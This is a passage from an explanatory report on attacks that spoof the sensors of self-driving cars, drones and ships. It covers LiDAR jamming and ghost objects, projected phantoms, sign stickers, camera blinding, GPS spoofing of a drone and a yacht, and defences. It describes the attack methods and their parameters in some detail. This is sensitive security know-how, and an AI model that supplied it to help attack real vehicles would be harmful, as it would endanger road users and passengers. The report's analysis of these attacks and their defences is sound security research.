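Before Sato and colleagues' work, researchers had tested removal only on stationary or very slow targets, partly because aiming was difficult. Earlier systems looked for the LiDAR with an ordinary camera, but in the team's tests such a camera could no longer find it at 10 metres. The team instead used an infrared camera, which detects the light the LiDAR emits, and could follow a car from 110 metres away.

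The researchers tested this on a straight, flat private road. A person drove the car, which had a LiDAR on its roof, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. The spoofer stood 2 metres from the lane. The pedestrian to be hidden stood 10 metres from the spoofer and, for safety, also 2 metres outside the lane. The researchers knew the LiDAR's height in advance, and their spoofer could only turn horizontally.

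They used the ordinary flood against the Livox Horizon, which randomises its timing, and the adaptive version against the fingerprinted AT128. The table gives the success rates at 60 km/h and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: found without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: found without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
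| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The Horizon result is strong evidence that the attack can hide a pedestrian. Between 20 and 40 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never with it. Higher speeds did not weaken the effect. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to brake and travels another 5 metres during a response time of 0.3 seconds, so it cannot stop in time if it first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres.

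A car travelling at 60 km/h makes about six LiDAR scans as it goes from 30 to 20 metres from a pedestrian. If the attack hides the pedestrian in 96% of scans and failures are independent, the pedestrian would stay hidden in all six about 78% of the time. Otherwise, the detector would register the pedestrian at least once, possibly just early enough for the car to stop, although a single detection might not make it brake. Sato and colleagues estimate that an attacker has to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely.

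The AT128 result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, but a car that detects the pedestrian at 40 metres still has twice the distance it needs to brake. At 20 to 30 metres the success rate was 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack, so the attack's effect is hard to separate from ordinary misses. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not trigger the attack. They expect a better receiver to fix this but have not shown it on the road.

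Sato and colleagues also injected a ghost wall into the data from a VLP-32c, an older LiDAR model with regular timing, on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall stayed at a fixed place on the road and averaged about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away and about 400 at less than 10 metres. They conclude that hard braking would be inevitable, but a person was driving, so they measured the false points and not a car's response to them.

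### The crash into a mock car

In a separate test, Sato and colleagues used the self-driving software Autoware to drive a small experimental vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR towards an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before the mock car without the attack, but drove into it when the LiDAR was flooded with pulses.

The test took place at night on the private road, with the vehicle moving at no more than 5 km/h to avoid damage to the site. Low speed makes the LiDAR easier to follow, but it also makes the attack last longer. The vehicle started 40 metres from the spoofer, so the approach took more than 20 seconds. At that speed, the vehicle could have stopped in well under a metre if the mock car had reappeared.

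In a matching test at up to 15 km/h, a quarter of the speed of the main road test, Autoware stopped the vehicle in front of a ghost wall and kept it there for as long as the attack continued.

No test combined high speed with self-driving software. The crash also involved an older LiDAR and an obstacle detector that relied on LiDAR alone, so it does not show how a commercial robotaxi with newer sensors and its own software would respond. Sato and colleagues think crashes at higher speeds are very likely feasible. They reason that the 60 km/h runs show the attack can keep up with the car, and the slow test shows what the software does when the attack succeeds.

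### Radio waves instead of light

An attacker can also interfere with a LiDAR's electronics using radio waves instead of a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this to five commercial LiDARs. Wires and circuit tracks inside the sensor act as unintended antennas, and the voltages they pick up mix with the genuine signals.

One target was the circuit that processes the returning light. Interfering with it shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres or made points disappear, and a carefully shaped signal added false points. On the VLP-16, the researchers injected more than 16,000 points, over five times as many as laser attacks had at the same rotation speed.

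Jin and colleagues also targeted parts that don't measure distance. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature, power supply and motor, partly because a laser that stops moving and keeps shining on one spot could injure someone's eyes. If these monitors report a fault, the LiDAR may treat its points as invalid or shut down. The researchers triggered both responses with false monitor readings. They erased points, and they switched off two of the LiDARs, the VLP-16 and the RS-M1, by interfering with the part that tracks the scanning motion. Both sensors stayed off after the interference ended and had to be restarted by hand.

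Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting check the timing of light, so they don't protect against a false temperature reading. The attacker also doesn't have to aim precisely. But while Sato's group began its laser attack at 110 metres, these researchers hid an object from only 5 metres away. They assume an attacker who follows the car, parks at the roadside or waits at a red light, and who has already tested a LiDAR of the same model. Their tests on moving targets showed only that the attack is feasible. A car can also detect a LiDAR shutdown more easily than the removal of one object, because the data stop altogether.

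A mirror can hide an object from LiDAR without the attacker transmitting any signal. Yahia and colleagues placed a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror in front of a traffic cone, 4 metres from a stationary car. The mirror reflected the laser pulses away from the sensor, so the cone disappeared from the point cloud. The attacker has to leave the mirror standing in the road.

### Recovering the scene from the waveform

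Sato and colleagues recommend that companies check whether the LiDAR is still providing usable data. They think software could detect the flood fairly easily because it leaves a distinctive random pattern. They suggest that the car then slow down, as human drivers do when they cannot see well, but they describe the right response as an open problem that depends on the situation.

Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, tried to recover the hidden objects. A LiDAR records how the intensity of the returning light changes over time, known as the full waveform, then calculates a distance from the strongest peak and discards the rest. During a jamming attack, the waveform still contains the true echo as a smaller peak, which the LiDAR discards.

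To find the true peak, the researchers made use of the way many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor, so all the active receivers record the same pattern of false pulses. True echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different point in the scene. This duplication of false pulses also limited ghosts on the VLP-32c, where false points appeared in pairs.

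In simulated attacks on two public driving datasets, averaging the waveforms and subtracting the result recovered less than half of the points, because traces of the false pulses remained and the subtraction also weakened the true echoes. The researchers therefore trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of the waveform as background, true echo or attack pulse. The software removes the attack pulses and takes the strongest remaining peak. With several lasers firing at once, this recovered 83% to 90% of the points.

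Yoshida and colleagues tested the defence on real attacks, using a LiDAR built with a major supplier to output the full waveform. Detectors found almost nothing without the defence, but with it they recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. The researchers had trained the network only on simulated attacks, so the result does not depend on training on data from this sensor.

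About a quarter of the vehicles were still hidden in the driving tests. The defence also needs data that LiDARs normally discard, so a car company could not add it just by updating the driving software. The network processed about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for a car, but it ran on a high-end graphics card. The researchers suggest running it only when a simpler program detects an attack.

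### Robotaxis in public service

No news outlet appears to have reported a malicious laser attack on a robotaxi in public service as of early December 2026. The attacks that make the news are much simpler. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymo cars in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In Denver, a man has been stopping Waymo cars by placing traffic cones around them, and throwing eggs at them, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police there count about 30 eggings since September, and that Waymo's fleet has driven more than 270 million miles.

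Gil (2026), in *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks*, relays a report that the Idaho National Laboratory is testing Chinese-made LiDARs for cybersecurity weaknesses. The concern there is the sensors themselves rather than a roadside attacker with a laser.

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that no one has tried. The laser light is invisible, and passengers and reporters may not notice an attack that causes no crash. But there are good reasons why such attacks might be rare. Sato and colleagues describe their equipment as costly, and a traffic cone is enough to stop a robotaxi. They suggest that an attacker might want to damage the reputation of self-driving cars, since a laser attack makes the technology itself appear to fail. Before publishing, they informed companies whose self-driving cars use LiDAR, and they note that robotaxis such as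 Waymo's may have their own countermeasures.

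## Projected phantoms and blinded cameras

A camera records light from any source, so an attacker can fool one by showing it a picture, without the precise timing that LiDAR spoofing requires. Researchers call a projected or displayed image a phantom when driving software mistakes it for a real object. Attackers can also degrade the camera's images with bright light, a flickering laser or sound.

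### Why a picture of a person passes for a person

Each pixel in a camera measures how much light arrives from one direction, but not how far the light has travelled. A person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres therefore covers the same pixels as an 85-centimetre picture of that person at 10 metres.

Software can estimate distance from the typical height of a person, the place where the feet meet the road, the difference between two cameras' views, or the way the image changes as the car moves. But an object detector can report a pedestrian without checking any of these. Developers train it on photographs of real people, cars and signs, and rarely on projections labelled as fakes. A projected pedestrian has the outline and colours of a real one, so the detector reports a pedestrian. It does the same for a photograph of a person on an advertisement.

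The attacks in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) include lane lines projected onto a test track. The paper distinguishes such phantoms from computed pixel changes that make a neural network misread an image. Those changes exploit a weakness in the network, whereas a phantom works because the network does its job. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which applies a similar idea to face recognition, argues that higher resolution makes sensors more susceptible to detailed fakes if they lack a proper defence.

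### Phantoms that last half a second

*MobilBye* (2019) describes an early version of the attack, in which a drone-mounted projector showed traffic signs to a Mobileye advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) in a moving car. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues investigated how briefly a phantom could appear and still work. They tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, which warns the driver, and the Tesla Model X's Autopilot, which also steers and brakes.

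In one test, the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 29 km/h. The car showed a pedestrian on its display and braked to 23 km/h. In another, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, projected lane markings made the Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. The Mobileye device identified projected road signs as real.

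To find the shortest display time that worked, the researchers showed the Tesla a stop sign on a screen 2 metres away for between one and 24 video frames. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The security company Kaspersky gives thresholds of about 400 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device. A car at 60 km/h travels about 7 metres in 400 milliseconds and 2 metres in 125 milliseconds.

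The researchers also hid a phantom stop sign in an advertisement. They used a television on a closed campus road as a stand-in for a digital billboard, and showed the sign in one corner of the picture for half a second. Autopilot stopped the car in the road. The project's website gives the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds, but the detailed description of the experiment gives 500, which fits the measured threshold better. According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, the team also wrote an algorithm that places the sign in a part of the picture where people are unlikely to look.

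An attacker who breaks into an internet-connected billboard does not have to go near the road, and the phantom leaves no physical evidence there. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a paper version, in which the attacker breaks into a computer network and adds a road sign to an advertisement before it goes to print. Because a printed phantom stays in place, investigators can find it, but it also works on every susceptible car that passes.

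Projectors are more limited than screens. Sunlight drowns out the projected image, headlights can wash it out, and surfaces such as brick or leaves distort it. A screen avoids most of these problems because it has its own light and a smooth surface.

### What the manufacturers replied

Nassi's team reported its findings to Tesla and Mobileye between May and October 2019. According to the researchers, as reported by Threatpost, Mobileye saw "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest" because the device had detected an image of a road sign and accepted it, as the company thought it should.

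This defence is reasonable for a device that reads signs for a human driver, because real signs are also flat, so flatness is little help in spotting a fake. It does not apply to a system that brakes for a flat image of a pedestrian.

Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to enable an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers replied that this change did not affect the results for the phantom pedestrian or the false lane markings. They left the stop-sign test out of that version of the paper, then included one on newer Tesla hardware when they published the billboard experiments later in 2020.

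The Model X in the pedestrian test also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a pedestrian made only of light. Nassi and colleagues think the car probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for anything the camera detects as an obstacle. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article republished by Ben-Gurion University, says the Tesla mostly responded sensibly to deliberate attempts to confuse it. That is fair for the pedestrian test, in which the car slowed by 6 km/h, but it is harder to defend a full stop in the road for a sign that appeared for half a second.

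### Four ways to recognise a fake

The researchers' proposed defence, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. When an object detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks examine it separately:

- The context network looks at the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures that a sign should not have, such as bricks or leaves.
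- The light network checks whether the sign is unusually bright.
- The depth network examines how parts of the picture move between frames.

A fifth network combines their results and classifies the sign as real or fake.

Movement reveals depth because a flat picture and a solid object change differently as the car approaches. Suppose a projected figure covers 4 metres of road, starting 10 metres ahead of a camera that is 1.4 metres above the ground. It covers the same part of the image as an upright figure 40 centimetres tall standing at the near end. After the car has driven 5 metres closer, the matching upright figure is 62 centimetres tall, whereas a real person's height would not change. This clue is much weaker for a sign projected onto a wall, since both the real sign and the fake are flat and upright, so the other three networks matter more in that case.

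The training images came from night drives through city streets and drives past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters found 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. Phantoms fooled seven road-sign detectors in 81% to 99.7% of cases, but in less than 1% on average when GhostBusters checked the results. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card.

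The test produced no false alarms, but it was small, and the researchers chose the decision threshold to get that result. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,700. A fleet of cars passes far more signs than that, and each false alarm could make a car ignore a real sign. The evaluation also covered only road signs, although a phantom pedestrian caused the braking in the projector test.

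The researchers used full knowledge of the networks to try eight methods of designing a phantom that fools GhostBusters as well as the sign detector. The combined system resisted these attacks much better than any of its four parts did alone, because a change that fools one network tends to leave clues that another can detect. A projector also controls only the light it adds, so it cannot give a wall the depth of a street.

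### Signs that a car remembers

Attackers can also alter a real sign, for example with printed stickers, although this is not strictly sensor spoofing. Most experiments used detectors that researchers had trained or downloaded. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy.

The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, and designed each sticker pattern using one of two publicly available detectors. They then drove the cars around the roof of a car park, past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. The team tested each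 combination three times.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two, both against stop signs on the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The results in the original papers were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the best published result failed on every car, while the attack with the worst hid a stop sign completely.

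Wang and colleagues offer one explanation for the failures. They showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars treated the sign as present until they had passed that place, whereas ordinary tracking software drops a missing object within about three seconds.

This memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the car stores a sign after detecting it once. If a car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack defeats each one independently with probability p, the sign stays hidden with probability pⁿ. An attack that works 90% of the time hides a sign through ten chances in only about 35% of cases. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for this memory, some with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

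For fake signs, the effect is reversed. The attacker needs only one success, so the probability of succeeding in n chances is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A fake that works 10% of the time has about a 65% probability of succeeding at least once in ten chances. Memory could therefore make a brief phantom much more effective, because the car may keep acting on a sign that has already disappeared from the billboard. Wang and colleagues derived this effect mathematically but did not test fake signs on the four cars. The occlusion check for LiDAR had the same trade-off because it exposed ghost cars but made real ones slightly easier to hide.

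Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the only car the stickers fooled did remember them. Differences between the manufacturers' neural networks probably matter too. Wang and colleagues also drove at only 8 km/h and used stickers designed on other detectors. An attacker who could practise on the same model of car might do better.

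### A wall painted to look like the road

A picture can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober tested a Tesla Model Y and a LiDAR-equipped Lexus against a foam wall that his team had painted to match the surrounding road and sky. The Lexus stopped, but the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, went through the wall without braking, according to InsideEVs.

The painted foam wall is a physical object that sends no signal, so it is similar to stickers on a stop sign. For a rule checker, the result is the same as that of a removal attack. LiDAR has the advantage because it measures the distance to the foam regardless of what is painted on it.

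Tesla supporters disputed the test. According to Futurism, some argued that Rober had switched off Autopilot just before the crash, and one alleged that Luminar, which supplied the LiDAR car, had paid him. Rober then posted raw footage and wrote, as quoted by EarlyGame, that Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before impact although his feet were not touching the pedals. Critics noticed that Autopilot came on at 39 mph in the original video and at 42 mph in the new footage, which suggests more than one run. Electrek concluded from the footage that Autopilot had been active and had disengaged itself less than a second before the crash.

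Exactly when Autopilot disengaged makes little difference to the result. At ordinary video frame rates, 17 frames last at most about 0.7 seconds, and a car at 40 mph (64 km/h) travels 13 metres in that time. Braking from that speed at 7 m/s² takes about 23 metres. To stop in time, a system that had recognised the wall would have needed to start braking well before Autopilot switched off, whatever the reason it did.

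A stronger objection was that Rober should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced software. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with it. InsideEVs reported that an older Model Y did not detect the wall in several attempts, and the driver had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped by itself, according to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*.

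The Cybertruck's result is evidence that cameras alone can detect a painted wall. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the two vehicles differed in hardware, software and camera position. A test with one painted wall is also weak evidence of how either vehicle would handle a different picture or different light.

### Bright light and the loss that goes unnoticed

An attacker can blind a camera with bright light alone, without projecting an image. Above a certain brightness, each pixel outputs its maximum value however strong the light is, an effect Xiao and colleagues call saturation. If a pedestrian and the background both exceed that brightness, the contrast between them disappears. The camera may respond by shortening its exposure, which makes everything outside the bright area too dark. When the light goes off, the picture stays dark until the exposure adjusts again, so an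 attacker can disrupt the camera repeatedly by switching the light on and off.

Petit and colleagues, who created false walls in laboratory attacks on a LiDAR, also blinded a Mobileye camera with light. As defences, they suggested overlapping cameras, light filters and lenses that darken in strong light. In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Yan, Xu and Liu blinded cameras with lamps and lasers and found that a laser could permanently damage the image sensor. Strong light does not always defeat a camera system. In another of Rober's tests, described in TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road*, the Tesla stopped for a child-sized dummy despite very bright lights pointed at the car.

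Software should be able to detect complete blinding, because large parts of the image suddenly turn uniformly white or black. It can then treat the unseen road as possibly blocked. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h and its camera fails just after showing 30 metres of clear road. If the car needs 20 metres to brake, it can still stop within that stretch, provided it starts braking within about 0.6 seconds and nothing moves into its path. With a phantom or an erased obstacle, the image looks normal, so the software has no reason to be cautious.

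Even if a car detects that its camera has been blinded, anyone with a bright enough light could force it to stop, perhaps in a dangerous place. But designers can prepare for this, for example with a second camera or a rule for pulling over.

Crashes that involved no attacker show that a car's software can fail to detect when its cameras are impaired. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the agency's investigation into nine crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, one of them fatal. The system relies entirely on cameras because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. In glare, fog or airborne dust, the software either failed to detect that its view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the crash.

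Tesla's own analysis suggested that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions the system still cannot recognise and noted that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

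Partial blinding is probably harder to recognise than total blinding, because a hazy picture still has road edges and lane lines and may lack only the contrast that would reveal a vehicle ahead. Darkness causes a similar problem. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, attributes Robotaxi's night-time limits to the difficulty of seeing pets. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by using just enough light to hide an object without triggering a warning.

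### Stripes from a flickering laser

Many digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another, so a light that flickers quickly brightens some rows and leaves others unchanged. If a sensor starts a new row every 20 microseconds and exposes each row only briefly, a one-millisecond flash affects a band of about 50 rows, and repeated flashes produce several bands.

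Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on seven cameras in *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) and found that the stripes could hide up to 75% of the objects a detector would otherwise report. Common measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack, because much of the picture stayed normal. The researchers instead added a part that recognises the stripes to the detector's neural network.

A coloured stripe over the image of a traffic light can also make the light appear to be the wrong colour. Yan, Xu and colleagues tested this attack in *Rolling Colors* (2022). Their best success rates were 86.25% for making a green light look red, which may cause an unnecessary stop, and 30% for making a red light look green, which could send a car into crossing traffic.

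Whether the car detects the attack depends on what its software checks. A test for a white image will miss a narrow stripe, and a planner will not slow the car for a traffic light that appears green. Comparing images from several cameras could expose the attack, since a stripe is unlikely to fall on the same object in all of them. A global shutter, which exposes every row at the same time, prevents this kind of stripe, although a strong laser can still saturate the image.

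### Sound that blurs the picture

Some cameras use motion sensors to keep the picture steady. When a gyroscope detects that the camera is turning, the stabiliser shifts the lens or the image in the opposite direction. If sound makes the gyroscope register a false rotation, the stabiliser corrects for movement that did not happen and blurs the picture. Sound can disturb a vehicle's or drone's own motion sensors in the same way.

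A small false rotation reading can blur a pedestrian's outline into the background. In a camera where one radian of angle corresponds to 1,500 pixels, a false reading of 0.5 radians per second during a 20-millisecond exposure can smear the image by 15 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide also spans 15 pixels at a distance of 50 metres.

In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used such blur to hide objects, make detectors report objects that were not there, and change how they classified real ones. They tested four academic detectors and the one in Baidu's Apollo. The attack works only on cameras with a stabiliser that responds to false motion, which limits its relevance more for cars than for drones.

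The blur is hard to identify as an attack from a single image, because vibration and fast movement produce the same effect. A separate motion sensor makes an attack easier to detect. If the stabiliser's gyroscope registers rapid shaking and the vehicle's gyroscope registers none, the software can treat the image as unreliable and slow the vehicle. The comparison fails if the sound disturbs both sensors in the same way, which is less likely when they have different natural frequencies.

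## False position and false motion

The state estimate can also be wrong about the machine's own position or motion. In the braking example, the car kept driving towards a real obstacle because the estimate placed the car in the next lane, or gave its speed as 30 km/h instead of 60. Researchers have produced such errors in controlled experiments by imitating satellite signals, falsifying the LiDAR points that a car compares with its map, and using sound to vibrate motion sensors. A false position can do more damage than a single ghost object because the machine uses its position to look up every lane, traffic light and no-fly zone on the map.

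### How a receiver turns delays into a position

A navigation satellite sends a message that gives its orbit and the time on its clock. It also sends a code, a long sequence of pulses that looks random but follows a fixed pattern. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy in time until it lines up with the received code. The shift gives the signal's travel time, and so the distance to the satellite. An error of one microsecond changes this distance by 300 metres.

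The receiver's own clock is not accurate enough for this, so every distance contains the same unknown error. For a satellite at position s_i, the receiver measures

r_i = |x − s_i| + c·b,

where x is the receiver's position, b is its clock error and c is the speed of light.

If every satellite signal arrives late by the same amount, the receiver computes the wrong time but the right position, because it treats the delay as a clock error. The position changes only if the delays differ between satellites.

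The simplest form of GNSS spoofing is the rebroadcast of genuine signals, which the European Space Agency calls meaconing in *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026). An antenna picks up the satellite signals, and a transmitter sends them on to a receiver somewhere else. All the signals travel the same extra distance from the antenna to the receiver, so the receiver counts the added delay as clock error and reports the antenna's position as its own.

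An attacker can choose the false position by generating counterfeit signals. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that this was long possible with civil GPS signals because their format is public, they carry no encryption or proof of origin, and most of the message is predictable. Military GPS signals use codes that outsiders cannot predict.

### A sudden jump or a slow drift

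A crude attack starts with jamming. The receiver loses the satellite signals, searches for them again and finds the stronger counterfeits. This leaves traces, because the signal disappears for a moment and the position or time then jumps. Simple software can reject an impossible new position, such as one that puts a ship 500 metres from where it was a second earlier.

A gradual takeover avoids a sudden jump in the receiver's position. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe counterfeit signals that are synchronized with the genuine ones, so the position does not change at first. The attacker makes the counterfeits slightly stronger so that the receiver follows them, then slowly changes their delays. The receiver's position drifts from the true one at a speed the machine could plausibly have.

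The gradual method is much harder because the attacker has to know the position of the victim's antenna to within a few metres, even while it moves. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build such a spoofer from scratch within a year. They also warned that a cheap commercial signal simulator, which cannot align its signals this way, would be enough to confuse a drone.

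### The drone that descended

In June 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security invited the Texas group to test its spoofer at White Sands Missile Range. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about 1.5 metres long. It hovered 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

A hovering drone compares its estimated position with the position it is supposed to hold and flies back if they differ. When the counterfeit signals made the drone appear to drift in one direction, the autopilot flew it in the opposite direction, so a false climb made it descend. In the last three demonstrations, the spoofer forced the drone down this way, and a safety pilot had to take over.

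The Hornet Mini descended even though it ignored GPS height and measured its height with an altimeter. Its navigation software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. The altimeter stayed accurate throughout, but the correction was too weak to cancel the error from the false GPS speed, so the combined height estimate was wrong.

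UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the team's test the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone can commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing, but Shepard and colleagues report only short-term control in three dimensions. The spoofed signals had replaced the drone's position feedback, so to steer it the operator needed constant, metre-level knowledge of its real position and a model of how its autopilot would react. They considered it easy to crash a drone but difficult to fly it along a chosen path.

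They also described defences inside the receiver. A power meter can detect a spoofer that drowns out the genuine signals. If the attacker avoids this by transmitting at just above the genuine power, the genuine signals still detectably distort the code match. However, signals reflected from buildings cause similar distortions, especially when the receiver is moving. Several antennas can help by measuring the directions the signals come from, but they add cost.

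Shepard and colleagues recommended that civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kg) be required to pass standard spoofing tests before flying in national airspace for non-recreational purposes. This rule would not have covered the Hornet Mini they had brought down, which weighs about 10 pounds.

### The yacht on a parallel course

A year later, the group spoofed the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht, in the Mediterranean with the owner's crew on board. The researchers transmitted from the upper deck towards the GPS antennas above the bridge, so they did not have to track a distant moving ship.

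The false position first drifted sideways at 0.5 m/s. After 200 metres the researchers raised the drift to 2 m/s, and after 700 metres they stopped it, which left the yacht on a track parallel to the planned one. The ship appeared to be leaving its course, so the captain steered back. Each correction kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned line and took the real ship further from it. According to UT Austin, no alarm sounded. Humphreys said that those on board could feel the turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line".

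The slow drift worked because it looked like an ocean current. The crew knows the current only by comparing GPS with the compass and the speed through the water, so a false drift produces the same readings as a real current. At 15 knots (7.7 m/s), a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s corresponds to a change in direction of less than 4 degrees, and ships normally correct for currents of this size.

Bhatti and Humphreys afterwards ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed. It uses dead reckoning to calculate where the ship should be from a known starting position, heading and speed. It raises an alarm if the GPS position differs from this by more than currents and wind would explain. The detector's usefulness depends on how often it compares the two positions, because a false drift is too small to stand out after a few seconds, but the ship may already have run aground after a few hours.

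The best interval between comparisons in this experiment was about 250 seconds. The slow stage took the yacht 200 metres off course in less than seven minutes, so the detector had time for only one or two comparisons and missed the attack. In the faster stage, it raised an alarm before the error reached 700 metres with four of the five comparison timings the researchers tried. The yacht's speed sensor was broken, so they assumed a constant speed, but they doubt that any detector using a ship's standard instruments could reliably catch the slow attack.

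The detector is useful in the open sea but of little help near a harbour, because its value depends on the width of safe water. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the probability that a ship leaves its safe corridor before the alarm, averaged over possible starting times of the attack. For a corridor extending 200 metres to each side, the worst attack in the experiment's range succeeded about 90% of the time. In another calculation, with slower drifts and one false alarm a month, the probability was still 67% at 3 kilometres and fell to nearly zero only at 7 kilometres.

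A rule checker that required the yacht to stay within 200 metres of its planned track would have approved the course throughout, because the checker would have tested the displayed position. Collision avoidance is less exposed to GPS spoofing because radar shows other ships relative to the yacht without using GPS, but radar cannot show underwater rocks.

Ships often carry a second GPS receiver as a backup, which helps if one breaks but not if both receive the same counterfeit signals. Near land, comparing the radar picture with the charted coastline would be a better check. Bhatti and Humphreys note that the two often match poorly even in normal conditions, which is why many crews do not rely on the comparison.

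### Steering consumer drones

Researchers have also looked at spoofing as a way to remove hostile drones from places such as airports, where a crash could injure people. This requires steering the drone, and the same false position can send two drones in different directions depending on the software that controls them. A hovering drone flies against the false drift, while a drone flying to a waypoint turns towards where the waypoint now appears to be.

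A drone's response to losing GPS can further complicate a spoofing attack, because the start of the attack can briefly interrupt the signal. Most consumer drones do not allow autopilot flight without GPS. When the signal disappears, some drones land and others switch to a mode that does not use GPS to hold position. Drones that switch modes behave in several different ways when a signal returns. Even a short interruption may therefore trigger a response that the attacker did not want.

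*An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, by Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, examines what it would take to control a drone completely by GPS spoofing alone. They built a signal generator that an operator can adjust in real time, and studied how the false signals interact with the drone's software, its other navigation aids and its vision sensors. For example, a downward-facing camera can reveal false drift if the ground stays still in the picture while GPS reports movement. A successful attack on a drone that navigates mainly by GPS is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work on a drone that also uses cameras.

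### Signed messages

Shepard and colleagues called for satellites to add a cryptographic signature to their civil signals. Europe's Galileo now does this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the service uses the existing Galileo signal, so a compatible receiver needs only suitable software and public keys.

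In OSNMA, the satellite attaches a short tag to its message, calculated with a secret key, and publishes the key later. The receiver stores the message and tag until the key arrives, then checks that the tag is correct and that the key belongs to a chain leading back to a digitally signed root key. An attacker has to produce a forged message's tag before the key is public, because the receiver accepts no new tags made with that key afterward.

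The receiver therefore needs to know roughly what time it is. If an attacker set its clock back far enough, the receiver would accept tags made with keys that were already public.

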